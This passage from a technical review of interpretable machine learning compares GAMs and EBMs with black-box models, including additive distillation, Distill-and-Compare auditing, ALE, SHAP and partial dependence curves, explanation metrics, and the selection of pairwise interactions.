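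GAMs also do better on small datasets. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on regression datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features. An EBM with four interaction terms had an average rank of 2.26, behind an earlier version of TabPFN (1.63) but ahead of XGBoost (3.30). *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes GAMs as competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but weaker where high-order interactions dominate.

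The EBM's low regression rating doesn't seem to be due to a poor choice of interpretable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For regression, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, performed best. For classification, the ranking was not stable. The comparison included no black boxes, so it doesn't measure the gap between them and interpretable models.

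### Earlier comparisons

The gap looked smaller in *GAM(e) Changer or Not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022), which compared five additive models with four black boxes and two simple models on 12 datasets. A black box had the best result on eight datasets and an additive model on five, with one tie counted for both. In classification, the best additive model was never more than 0.012 behind in F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

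In regression, the largest difference in error was 0.019, for bicycle rentals. An EBM with ten pair terms had an error of 0.060, nearly 50% higher than XGBoost's 0.041. A spline GAM without pair terms had an error of 0.182, more than four times XGBoost's.

Zschech and colleagues concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Largely the same researchers reached the same conclusion in a bigger study, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024), which compared seven GAMs with seven standard models on 20 datasets, using 68,500 training runs. The conclusion still holds for many datasets when GAMs are compared with older black boxes, but it is much harder to defend when they are compared with the foundation models, at least for regression.

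### Rudin's argument for using the interpretable model

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people who make high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. An explanation of a black box only approximates it, so it must be wrong about some cases. If it were right about every case, it could replace the black box. Rudin also held that black boxes rarely predict better than interpretable models. Zschech and colleagues write that anyone who wants to use a black box in a critical application should first prove that no interpretable model predicts as well.

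*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin et al., 2021) defends the claim about accuracy, arguing that most algorithms perform similarly on tabular data and that researchers have built interpretable networks for images without losing accuracy. It also notes that benchmarks usually keep the data fixed, whereas in practice people can correct the data after seeing what a model has learned. For example, exposing the miscoded heart rates would not raise the pneumonia GAM's benchmark score.

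The 2026 ratings no longer support the claim about accuracy for tabular data in general, but Rudin's demand for proof doesn't depend on that claim. A hospital or bank can train both kinds of model on its own data and see whether the black box is better, and by how much. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) similarly recommends starting with a linear model or a small tree, moving on to a GAM and then to more complex models, and measuring the gain at each step.

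A different objection is that people may misunderstand an "interpretable" model even when they can see its exact coefficients or curves. In a user study for *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, skilled participants could not reliably reproduce what small logistic regression models do, even when shown the coefficients. The paper predicts that GAMs would be harder to understand, and proposes approximating a trained model with straight-line pieces that are easier to follow. *BAM* argues that the curves and pair terms of EBMs are often too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know.

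Rudin's advice also assumes that the person who needs the explanation can choose the model. A regulator or a rejected loan applicant usually can't, and has to deal with a black box that somebody else chose.

### Equally accurate models can rely on different features

A GAM that matches a black box's accuracy may rely on different features. For example, if the outcome is x₁ + x₂, where the two features are independent and have the same variance, a model that uses only x₁ is as accurate as a model that uses only x₂. Each explains half of the variance in the outcome, but their predictions are uncorrelated.

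The more accurate two models are, the less they can disagree. If each explains a share R² of the variance, the correlation between their predictions is at least 2R² − 1. This minimum is 0 in the example, and 0.8 when both models explain 90 per cent of the variance. In classification, two models that are each wrong in 10 per cent of cases can disagree in up to 20 per cent of cases. Even models with identical predictions can use different features if the features are correlated, as in the example of the two thermometers.

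Zschech and colleagues found that two GAMs with pair terms performed similarly but relied on features differently. On census data about income, an EBM had an F1 score of 0.866 and GAMI-Net, which builds its curves from neural networks, had 0.856. The EBM gave several features almost equal importance, whereas GAMI-Net relied mostly on a single feature, which may have absorbed part of the effects of the others. A GAM and a black box have even less in common, so similar accuracy alone is poor evidence that they rely on the same features.

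### Training a GAM on a black box's outputs

Distillation avoids this problem by changing what the GAM learns from. Let F(x) be the black box's output and G(x) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + … + hₚ(xₚ) the GAM. In regression, a rival GAM minimises its average squared distance from the true outcomes y, while an imitation minimises its average squared distance from F:

rival: (1/n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − G(xⱼ))²

imitation: (1/n) Σⱼ (F(xⱼ) − G(xⱼ))²

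The sums run over n training cases. With enough data and flexible curves, the imitation approaches the best additive fit to the black box, so it can't reproduce any interaction that this fit leaves out.

*Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) proposed additive imitations of this kind and tested them on neural networks. The main network had two hidden layers of 512 units each. GAMs made of splines and GAMs made of small trees gave similar results. *Interpretable Machine Learning with an Ensemble of Gradient Boosting Machines* (Konstantinov and Utkin, 2020) describes a method that fits a GAM either to the black box's outputs for a whole dataset or to its outputs for artificial cases near one input, much as LIME fits a linear model.

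### What the imitation describes

To check that an imitation reproduces the black box's mistakes, Tan and colleagues generated 50,000 points from a function with no interactions:

y = 3x₁ + x₂³ − π^x₃ + exp(−2x₄²) + 1/(2 + |x₅|) + x₆ log|x₆| + √(2|x₇|) + max(0, x₇) + x₈⁴ + 2 cos(πx₈)

The features were independent and ranged from −1 to 1, and two further features had no effect. Tan and colleagues trained two networks on these data, the main one and a small one with a single layer of eight units, and then trained a GAM to imitate each.

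| Model | Typical error against the true values |
|---|---|
| GAM trained on the labels | 0.02 |
| Main network | 0.14 |
| GAM imitating the main network | 0.12 |
| Small network | 0.46 |
| GAM imitating the small network | 0.46 |

The GAM trained on the labels reproduced the true curves almost perfectly. A GAM trained to imitate a network has the same form and could have done so too, so its larger error must come from the network. The main network's imitation missed some of the complicated parts of the true curves, and the small network's imitation was further off. The GAM trained on the labels, with an error of 0.02, therefore describes the data best, but the main network's imitation, with an error of 0.12, describes that network better.

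The imitation was slightly more accurate than the main network. A likely reason is that the network combines all its features in every layer, which creates interactions that the data don't contain, and an additive imitation leaves them out. Because the features are independent, the network's squared error is the squared error of its additive part plus the average square of its interactions. The additive part's squared error is about 0.12² and the total is about 0.14², so roughly a quarter of the network's squared error came from the spurious interactions and the rest from errors in its curves.

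Tan and colleagues then added three interactions to the function: x₁x₂, |x₃|^(2|x₄|) and 1/cos(x₃x₅x₆). The product x₁x₂ has no main effects on these data, so it did not visibly change the curves. At a given value of x₄, |x₃|^(2|x₄|) averages 1/(2|x₄| + 1). This average peaks sharply at x₄ = 0, and the peak appeared in the imitation's curve for x₄. A reader could not tell from the curves that the peak comes from an interaction with x₃.

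### Results on real data

The next experiment used five real datasets, on bicycle rentals, loans, gamma-ray telescope signals (Magic), pneumonia and credit applications (FICO). The first two rows of the table give typical errors (lower is better), and the others give AUC in per cent (higher is better).

| Dataset | Network | Additive imitation | Imitation with pair terms | Decision tree imitation | Sparse linear imitation |
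|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.39 |
| Loans | 1.91 | 2.35 | 2.13 | 2.66 | 3.45 |
| Magic | 94.1 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 91.4 | 86.9 |
| Pneumonia | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 79.4 | 82.1 |
| FICO | 79.4 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 78.2 | 79.2 |

The additive imitation lost a lot of accuracy on bicycle rentals, where the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. Adding pair terms recovered more than half of the loss. On the pneumonia and credit data, the additive imitation was as accurate as the network. But a sparse linear imitation was almost as accurate, so these datasets are an easy test.

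The figures compare each imitation with the true outcomes rather than with the network, so they are limited evidence of fidelity. For bicycle rentals, they do show that the imitation differs from the network by at least 0.60, because root-mean-square errors behave like distances and the imitation is 0.98 from the true outcomes while the network is 0.38 from them. The pneumonia figures give no such bound, and the equal AUCs don't prove that the imitation and the network rank patients in the same way.

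Additive models trained to imitate the network were usually more accurate than additive explanations not fitted to its outputs, such as sums of partial dependence curves. On the loan data, the partial dependence curves had an error of 4.31, and SHAP values averaged at each value of a feature had an error of 5.10. The SHAP values for individual cases had an error of 1.99, but averaging them into one curve per feature removes most of the information about interactions.

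### Changing the labels for one feature

The bicycle data contain both the temperature and the "feeling temperature", which have a correlation of 0.988. Tan and colleagues doubled the number of rentals whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18, then retrained the network and its imitation. A new bump appeared in the curves for both variables, though ideally it would have appeared only in the temperature curve, because the change depended on temperature alone.

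For comparison, they raised the outcome by 1.0 whenever humidity was between 55 and 65. Humidity has no correlation above 0.35 with any other feature. They did not report a similar spread to other curves in this case.

Tan and colleagues conclude that one can't interpret the curves of correlated features separately. Their experiment doesn't show where the second bump came from. The network may have learned to use feeling temperature, in which case the imitation correctly included the bump. Or the network may have used only temperature, and the imitation may have divided the effect between two nearly indistinguishable features. One could check by changing only feeling temperature in the network's input.

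### What people could read from the curves

A faithful imitation is of little use if people can't read it, so Tan and colleagues also ran a study with 50 people. The participants were doctoral students in technical subjects or graduates who had taken a course in machine learning. Each saw a single explanation of the network for bicycle rentals and was asked to rank the features by importance, describe how demand depends on the hour, calculate the effect of a temperature rise from 15 to 20 at 11 o'clock, and look for an error in the data.

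The main comparison involved 24 people. Some saw five additive curves, and the others saw a decision tree of depth 4 that used the same five features. The two explanations were about equally accurate, with errors of 1.07 and 1.16. A tree of depth 6 would have been slightly more accurate, but its 64 leaves would have made it too large to read.

| Task | Additive curves | Tree of depth 4 |
|---|---|---|
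| Ranked the top two features correctly | 75% | 58% |
| Ranked all five features correctly | 45% | 0% |
| Described the morning and late-afternoon peaks | 75% | 0% |
| Calculated the effect of the temperature change | 33% | 25% |
| Found the error in the data | 33% | 8% |
| Average time | 11.7 minutes | 17.5 minutes |

With about a dozen people in each group, several of these differences are tiny. The groups differed by one person in calculating the temperature effect and by about three in finding the error. The result for all five features is clearer, but 42 per cent of the tree's readers swapped the two least important features. The result for the hourly peaks is the most convincing. Readers of the curves described the morning and evening commutes, while readers of the tree mostly described demand that rises during the day and falls at night.

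Another 14 people saw smaller versions with two features. All the readers of the small tree calculated the temperature effect correctly, compared with 14 per cent of those who saw two curves. A tree shows its predictions as numbers, whereas the reader of a curve has to estimate two heights and subtract them. The last 12 people saw either a sparse linear model or a list of rules. The linear model was the quickest to read and 83 per cent of its readers calculated the effect correctly, but it did not show the daily peaks. Nobody who saw the rules ranked the features correctly.

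All these tasks test whether people understand the imitation, not whether they could predict what the network would do. Since the imitation misses much of the network's behaviour, someone could read all five curves correctly and still be wrong about the network's prediction for a particular hour.

### Auditing somebody else's model

Imitations are most useful to people who can't replace the black box. In 2018 Tan, Caruana and two co-authors proposed Distill-and-Compare, a method for auditing a company's model without access to it. The auditor has a set of cases with the model's scores and the outcomes that followed, trains one GAM on the scores and another on the outcomes, and compares the two sets of curves. Suppose a lender's model scores people under 25 as much riskier than people of 30, but the repayment records show little difference. The two age curves will diverge below 25, so the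 auditor knows to ask about the scores for that age group.

The comparison works for squared error because the best additive fit to a difference is the difference between the best additive fits. If the scores and outcomes are on the same scale and both GAMs fit well, subtracting one set of curves from the other therefore gives the best additive fit to the black box's errors. Because this fit is additive, it can miss errors that depend on combinations of features. For example, if the lender's model is too harsh on young people in one district and too lenient on them in another, the errors can cancel in the age curve. The two GAMs may also divide credit differently among correlated features, so a difference between their curves may not reflect an error in the black box.

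Some auditors have the model but not the data. Lucchese, Orlando and colleagues (2023), in *GAM Forest Explanation*, consider a certification body that receives a forest of decision trees without its training data, for example because the data are private. The body can build an imitation from the forest alone:

1. Add up how much each feature reduced the prediction error across all the trees, and keep the most important features.
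2. For each of these features, collect the thresholds at which the trees split. The thresholds are densest where the forest's output changes most.
3. Create artificial cases by drawing each feature's value at random from points based on its thresholds, and ask the forest for its predictions.
4. Fit a spline GAM to these predictions, with a few pair terms if necessary.

They tested this on a forest of 1,000 trees trained on an additive function of five features. The GAM explained 98.6 per cent of the variance in the forest's predictions on the original test data, which had not been used to fit the GAM. When they added three interactions to the function and three pair terms to the GAM, the figure fell to 93.8 per cent.

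A forest that predicts the critical temperature of superconductors was harder to imitate. It used 81 features, and Lucchese and colleagues chose a GAM with seven curves because adding more curves or pair terms made little difference. The GAM's predictions typically differed from the forest's by about 9 kelvin, which is large given that the forest's typical error against the measured temperatures was 11.7 kelvin.

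Drawing each feature separately also makes the features independent in the artificial cases, so a feature that the forest never uses gets a flat curve. The same approach would help to find the source of the second bump in the bicycle data. However, many artificial cases are unrealistic, as with partial dependence.

Artificial cases also make it possible to deceive an auditor. Tan and colleagues cite work by Slack and co-authors, who built models that discriminated against real people but whose explanations looked innocuous. The models detected the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate and gave unbiased outputs for them. An imitation trained on artificial cases could miss the bias for the same reason. Distill-and-Compare is less vulnerable because it uses the scores that real people received.

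## How much of a black box fits in one curve per feature?

Selbæk and Hammer turn an existing explanation, such as a set of partial dependence curves, into a predictor instead of training a new GAM to imitate the black box. For a new case, they read each feature's curve at that case's value, add the readings to the average prediction, and compare the total with the black box's output.

Their score is the share of the variance in the black box's predictions that these totals reproduce, on cases that played no part in computing the explanation:

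R² = 1 − (average squared difference between total and prediction) / (variance of the predictions)

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always giving the average prediction. A negative score is worse than that.

Selbæk and Hammer fit only the overall level. A flexible model trained on the curve readings could have relearned interactions or repaired a bad curve, and the score would then have reflected that model's ability as well as the explanation's content. Their method resembles studies in which people predict a model's output from its explanations, but it measures only how much information the curves contain, not whether anyone understands them. They applied it to partial dependence, SHAP, LIME and accumulated local effects.

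### Accumulated local effects

When features depend on each other, partial dependence relies on the model's output for combinations of feature values that hardly ever occur. To avoid this, Apley (2016) proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*.

1. Divide the feature's range into K intervals that contain about the same number of cases.
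2. For each case, compute the model's output with the feature at the top of the case's interval and at the bottom, leave the other features unchanged, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains the value x. The sum is the height of the curve at x.
5. Shift the whole curve so that it averages zero over the data.

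In the thermometer example, a patient who reads 39 °C on both thermometers might have the first reading changed to 38.9 and 39.1, but never to 36. For a smooth model f and very narrow intervals, the curve is

ALEⱼ(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xⱼ | Xⱼ = z] dz − constant

where the integral runs from the lowest value of the feature up to x. If the model is a GAM, all the other terms cancel in step 2, so ALE recovers the model's own curve even when the features are dependent. It is also cheap. ALE needs two model outputs per case, while partial dependence needs one for every point on the curve, which makes it 25 times as expensive for a curve with 50 points.

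Apley tested partial dependence and ALE on 200 cases with two nearly equal features and the outcome x₁ + x₂². A regression tree fitted these data well, but its partial dependence curve for x₁ was much too high at low values, because it included the tree's inaccurate predictions for combinations of low x₁ and high x₂ that never occurred in the data. The ALE curve stayed close to the correct straight line. Apley then trained neural networks on 50 new datasets with some noise. ALE was accurate every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

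ALE's weakness is that each step of the curve depends only on the cases in one interval. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the curves vary with the sample used to draw them. For one feature of a tuned XGBoost model, with samples of 250 cases, this variance was 0.065 for ALE and 0.0006 for partial dependence. But in another simulation, where two features had a correlation of 0.9, ALE was far more accurate. With 1,250 cases, the mean squared error for one of those features was 0.016 for ALE and 0.28 for partial dependence, each measured against its own correct curve.

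### Turning SHAP and LIME into curves

SHAP produces a list of numbers for each case. To get a curve for a feature, Selbæk and Hammer plot its SHAP values against the feature's values, divide the cases into 20 groups of equal size along the horizontal axis, and join the group averages with straight lines. LIME's coefficients are slopes, so Selbæk and Hammer first multiply each one by the feature's distance from its average to get a contribution, then proceed as for SHAP.

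They warn against the alternative of predicting a new case from the SHAP values of nearby cases. This method would add up each neighbour's SHAP values, average these sums with more weight on closer neighbours, and add the average prediction. But a case's SHAP values always add up to its prediction minus the average prediction, so the result is just a weighted average of the neighbours' predictions. If a patient's contributions were +0.8, +0.4 and −0.2, replacing them with 0, 0 and +1.0 would give the same result. The test would therefore give invented SHAP values the same score as real ones with the same sum.

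### Results on 13 real datasets

The real datasets had between 270 and 8,192 rows. Eight had a yes-or-no outcome and five had a numerical one. Selbæk and Hammer trained random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines (which predict from a case's similarity to selected training cases) on each dataset. They repeated everything for 20 random splits into training and test data.

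The first three numeric columns give R² against the black box. The last column gives AUC against the true labels, for the yes-or-no datasets only.

| Source of curves | R², curves as they are | R², curves rescaled | R², curves shuffled | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 | 0.895 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 | 0.870 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 | 0.890 |
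| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 | 0.845 |

SHAP's curves reproduce about 80 per cent of the variance in the black boxes' predictions. This is significantly more, in the statistical sense, than ALE's or partial dependence's curves reproduce, but the difference between those two is not significant. Shuffling the heights along each curve pushes every score below zero, so the scores depend on the curves' shapes.

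For the "rescaled" column, Selbæk and Hammer multiplied each curve by a constant chosen to fit the black box's training predictions. This reduces SHAP's lead over partial dependence from 0.096 to 0.018, so most of the lead comes from the heights of the curves rather than their shapes. LIME gains the most from rescaling because its local regressions shrink their coefficients towards zero, which makes its curves too flat. In regression mode, LIME's software also stores a second copy of the coefficients with the signs reversed, and an analyst who reads the wrong copy gets every effect backwards.

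Selbæk and Hammer also drew curves without any explanation method, by averaging the black box's predictions within each group of feature values. After rescaling, these curves had an average R² of 0.781. SHAP, ALE and partial dependence improved on this average by at most about 0.04, while LIME scored lower.

On the true labels, the average AUC was 0.917 for the black boxes, 0.900 for a spline GAM trained on the labels, 0.895 for the SHAP curves, and 0.883 for a linear model, which still beat ALE and LIME. Selbæk and Hammer see this as evidence against Rudin's advice to use interpretable models, since a user can keep the more accurate black box and still get explanations that convey almost as much as the GAM. But the SHAP curves are themselves an additive model, slightly less accurate than the GAM, so they can't show a user what the black box does better than a GAM, which is the reason for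 keeping the black box.

### Why SHAP leads when features are dependent

On five synthetic datasets with independent features, SHAP scored 0.005 below partial dependence, and it scored lower on all five. Theory predicts this because, when features are independent, the partial dependence curves add up to the best additive fit. Averaging SHAP values at each value of a feature estimates the same curve with more noise, since each interaction's share averages out to zero. SHAP scored higher on 12 of the 13 real datasets, whose features are dependent.

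The product x₁x₂ shows how dependence can reverse the order. Let both features be normally distributed with average 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.5. The SHAP value of x₁ is then half of x₁x₂, minus a constant. Among cases with the same x₁, the average of x₂ is 0.5x₁, so the averaged SHAP curve is 0.25(x₁² − 1). ALE gives the same curve, because the average slope at z is 0.5z and its integral is 0.25z². (Apley's paper prints a curve twice as high, which doesn't follow from its own definition.)

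| Source of curves | Curve for x₁ at correlation 0.5 | R² at correlation 0.5 | R² at correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP or ALE | 0.25(x₁² − 1) | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Average prediction at each value | 0.5(x₁² − 1) | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Best additive fit | 0.4(x₁² − 1) | 0.64 | 0.99 |

Partial dependence misses everything, and the simple averages count the shared effect of the two features twice, an error that becomes serious when the features are highly correlated. SHAP and ALE come close to the best fit. The example doesn't explain why ALE did so much worse than SHAP on real data. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that interactions cancelled ALE's advantage over partial dependence. Noise is another possible reason, because the smallest dataset leaves only about ten training cases for each of the 20 intervals.

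Selbæk and Hammer calculated an additive share for each black box from its partial dependence curves. If the features were independent, no additive explanation could score above this share. On the real data, 48 per cent of the scores for SHAP, ALE and LIME were above it. The product example also explains how this can happen, because its calculated share is 0 but its best additive fit reaches 0.64.

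### Rescaling as a check for dependence

When features are independent, rescaling partial dependence curves can improve the fit only by chance. Selbæk and Hammer therefore propose using the improvement as a test for dependence, which doesn't require estimating the features' joint distribution. They tried it on synthetic data with eight features, where the outcome was a mixture of an additive function and three products. They could set the strength of the products and the correlation between features separately.

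| Correlation | Boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1% to +0.3% | −4.1% to −1.5% | −0.3% to +0.3% | −0.4% to +0.1% |
| 0.30 | +1.4% | +0.9% | +2.4% | +2.0% |
| 0.60 | +4.8% | +4.1% | +18% | +7.2% |
| 0.85 | +7.1% | +3.9% | +59% | +38% |

The figures give the relative change in R² after rescaling. The range in the first row covers five strengths of interaction, so even strong interactions don't produce a false alarm. But the gain doesn't measure how strong the dependence is, since the same data gave 4 per cent for one model and 59 per cent for another. Selbæk and Hammer think the difference comes from how models behave away from the data. A tree can only return values it learned from real cases, while a neural network can extrapolate to extreme values and distort its partial dependence curves. They didn't test this explanation.

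They conclude that leaving the curves unscaled lowers R² by only 1 to 2 per cent at correlations typical of real data. Their own results on real data suggest a larger loss: rescaling raised the average R² for partial dependence from 0.702 to 0.805. This gain of about 15 per cent is closer to the synthetic results at a correlation of 0.60.

### Earlier and later measurements

*Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) had already proposed almost the same quantity as a measure of how strongly a model's features interact. This interaction strength is 1 − R² for the sum of the model's ALE curves. It is zero for a GAM, and a value of 0.30 means the curves do not explain 30 per cent of the variance.

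| Dataset | Random forest | Support vector machine | Boosted GAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals per day | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Boston house prices | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Superconductors | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Age of abalone (a shellfish) | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0 |

Molnar and colleagues used daily totals of bicycle rentals, which can't contain the interaction between the hour and the working day. Their low values for bicycle rentals therefore needn't contradict the poor result for additive imitations in the experiments of Tan and colleagues.

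They intended the measure for choosing between models. On the abalone data, the random forest and the support vector machine were equally accurate, so they would prefer the support vector machine, because its curves describe it better. A search for models of white-wine quality, rated from 0 to 10, showed that such a preference can lead to a larger error. The most accurate model had an average error of 0.41 and an interaction strength of 0.64. The best model with an interaction strength of 0.2 or less had an error of 0.52.

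Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their additive share is the same statistic, except that they use partial dependence and test it on new data. They add the condition under which it is a true ceiling. Without independence, interaction strength is also only approximate. For the product with a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.45, although the best additive fit misses only 0.36.

Fitting the curves directly to the black box avoids some of these problems. Ferrere and colleagues tested their method, which handles dependent features, on XGBoost models and neural networks for six datasets. For five of the twelve black boxes, they report the fit of main effects alone, which reproduced 86 to 94 per cent of the variance. The other seven results include pair terms, so these five may have been the easiest to describe with single-feature curves. But the method can also understate how additive a model is. It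 reproduced only 94 per cent of the variance of a neural additive model for California house prices, even though that model has no interactions.

### Testing the metrics that rate explanations

Researchers have proposed many other scores for explanations. Selbæk and Hammer tested five of them by scoring explanations alongside deliberately damaged copies and checking how often the original scored higher. They damaged the curves by adding random noise or by shuffling their heights. Random guessing would pick the original half of the time.

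| Metric | What it rewards | Correct, slight noise | Correct, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Contributions that match the change in output when features are replaced by their averages | 94% | 100% |
| R² against the black box | Curves that add up to the model's predictions | 93% | 99% |
| Max-sensitivity | Contributions that change little when the input changes slightly | 96% | 96% |
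| Infidelity | Contributions that predict how the output responds to small random changes | 76% | 35% |
| Sparseness | Contributions concentrated on a few features | 37% | 29% |
| Complexity | Contributions concentrated on a few features, by a different formula | 34% | 28% |

The shuffled explanation usually got a better infidelity score than the original. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to infidelity responding mostly to the sizes of the contributions, which shuffling leaves unchanged. That would explain a result near 50 per cent but not one as low as 35 per cent. Drawing straight lines between shuffled heights makes the contributions slightly smaller on average, which may account for the rest.

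Sparseness and complexity usually gave the damaged version a better score, both after shuffling and at every level of noise. Noise makes some features look more important than they are, and both metrics give better scores when importance is concentrated in fewer features. Neither is meant to measure whether an explanation is correct, but a reader who sees them next to metrics that are could easily mistake a better score for a better explanation.

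The test favours some metrics by design. Max-sensitivity does well because noisy and shuffled curves are jagged, but it would give a perfect score to an explanation that assigned every case the same contributions. Selbæk and Hammer's metric also works directly on the curves they damaged. They don't claim it is better than faithfulness correlation, and the difference between the two was not significant.

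### What the scores leave out

A method can't raise its additive score by describing interactions. Selbæk and Hammer left out the surfaces that partial dependence and ALE can both produce for pairs of features. Averaging SHAP values into curves discards most of each case's share of the interactions, so SHAP's score of 0.80 applies to its average curves, not to its explanations of individual cases.

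The choice of scale also affects the score. Selbæk and Hammer explained yes-or-no predictions as probabilities, so even a GAM that is additive in log-odds would get less than a perfect score. Log-odds caused a different problem, because tree ensembles often predict a probability of exactly 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite and have to be cut off somewhere. On a dataset where 60 per cent of the predictions were at these extremes, the additive share was −2.11, purely because of the cut-off.

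Selbæk and Hammer excluded one real dataset, on gamma-ray telescope signals, because partial dependence described one of the support vector machines trained on it so badly that this result dominated the averages. They admit that the exclusion removed the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts. The average of 0.70 for partial dependence is therefore too favourable. Selbæk and Hammer also didn't vary the number of intervals or groups used to draw the curves.

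Even a high R² allows large errors for individual cases. With an R² of 0.80, the typical error is 45 per cent of the standard deviation of the predictions, and with 0.54 it is 68 per cent. The errors can be much larger for unusual cases, such as the patient who had neither the drug nor the gene. Molnar and colleagues plotted how the prediction for each case changed as they varied one feature. The lines for a linear model all ran parallel to the average curve. But when they plotted boosted trees, which had the highest interaction strength of the three models compared, the lines diverged and the average curve described few of them well.

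## Does adding interaction terms solve the problem?

The obvious repair for a GAM that misses interactions is to add terms for the features that interact. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, proposed a model of this kind, the GA2M:

g(E[y]) = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The first sum is an ordinary GAM, and the second covers a selected list of feature pairs. Lou and colleagues limited the interactions to pairs because a function of two features can still be shown in one plot. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), with its default pair terms, is a GA2M.

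An interaction term for two features is drawn as a heat map, with one feature along each axis and colour showing the contribution. In the drug-and-gene example, where the output is 1 only for patients with both, the map has four cells. The contribution is +0.25 for patients with both or neither, and −0.25 for patients with only one. A reader finds the patient's cell and adds its value to the values from the two features' curves.

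The map can be misleading on its own. The cell for patients with neither the drug nor the gene shows +0.25, but their total output is 0, because the constant adds another 0.25 and the two curves each subtract 0.25. The map also has a definite meaning only after purification, which moves any main effects out of the pair terms and into the curves.

### Choosing the pairs

With p features there are p(p − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 features and 4,950 for 100. The thorough way to choose among them is to fit a function for every pair, add the best one, refit the whole model and start again. Lou and colleagues found this too slow for large datasets, so they devised a shortcut called FAST:

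1. Fit the one-feature curves and compute the error that remains for each case.
2. For each pair, cut the range of both features once, which divides the cases into four groups.
3. Predict each case's remaining error by the average of its group, and add up the squared differences.
4. Try every position of the two cuts and keep the smallest sum. A small sum indicates a strong interaction.
5. Rank the pairs, keep as many as the computing budget allows, and fit their terms to the remaining error while the curves stay fixed.

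For the drug and the gene, the best additive fit leaves errors of +0.25 and −0.25. One cut on each feature puts each of the four combinations in its own group, so predicting each group's average leaves no error.

On a test function with ten features and 10,000 cases, FAST put ten of the 11 interacting pairs at the top of its ranking in about ten seconds. The most accurate rival method needed almost a week. But the task gets much harder as features are added. With 100 features, FAST needed at least a million cases to reach an average precision of 0.7, where 1 means that every true pair ranks above every false one.

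Correlation between features can also lead FAST to select pairs that don't interact. When Lou and colleagues gave an irrelevant feature a correlation of 0.95 with a feature that did interact, FAST also selected a pair containing the irrelevant feature. That pair's term shrank quickly once all the selected pairs were fitted together, so the size of a fitted term is better evidence of an interaction than the fact that FAST selected the pair.

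On ten real datasets, adding pairwise interaction terms to a GAM cut its error by an average of 16 per cent in regression and 19 per cent in classification. Random forests had errors 17 and 21 per cent lower than the GAM's. Some of these GA2Ms would be very hard to read, since Lou and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 pairs. On a telecommunications dataset with fewer than 1,200 possible pairs, adding 1,000 random pairs reduced the error from 21.6 to 11.4, and adding the 1,000 that FAST chose reduced it to 10.6.

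GA2Ms made of neural networks also have a problem with memory. Kishimoto and colleagues could not run versions with a term for every pair of features when there were more than about 100 features. Their feature-selection layer avoids this by choosing a fixed number of pairs during training.

### Three-way parity

Pair terms can fail completely. Take three independent features that are each −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let the model be their product:

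f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁x₂x₃

The output is +1 if an even number of features are −1, and −1 otherwise, which is why this function is known as parity. Suppose that we know x₁ and x₂. The output is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, because x₃ is. More formally, for any function h of x₁ and x₂,

E[x₁x₂x₃ · h(x₁, x₂)] = E[x₁x₂ · h(x₁, x₂)] · E[x₃] = 0

The same holds for the other two pairs. The product is therefore uncorrelated with every possible pair term and every curve, so the best GA2M is the constant 0 and explains none of the variance. FAST would not detect any interaction either, since the average in each of its four groups is zero. Yet a decision tree with three levels of splits can represent the function exactly.

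The failure depends on the data being evenly balanced. If each feature is +1 in 90 per cent of cases, curves alone explain 60 per cent of the variance of the same product, and adding pair terms raises this to 94 per cent.

Pair terms also seem to miss a good deal on some real datasets. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compares several models on 24 datasets. In predicting a motor symptom score for Parkinson's disease, an EBM had a typical error of 4.11 without pair terms and 2.57 with them, while XGBoost had 1.44. The remaining gap may come from interactions among three or more features, but it may also come from omitted pairs, because the EBM included only 18 of the 171 possible pairs of its 19 features.

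### Letting a foundation model choose

Jia and colleagues replace FAST with a search through a tabular foundation model. Their method, TabDistill, works as follows:

1. Give the dataset to the foundation model TabPFN.
2. For each case, hide different combinations of features from TabPFN and record its predictions.
3. Describe these predictions with a formula that has only a few terms, and note which groups of two or three features appear in it.
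4. Count how often each group appears across the cases, and give the most frequent ones to an EBM as interaction terms.

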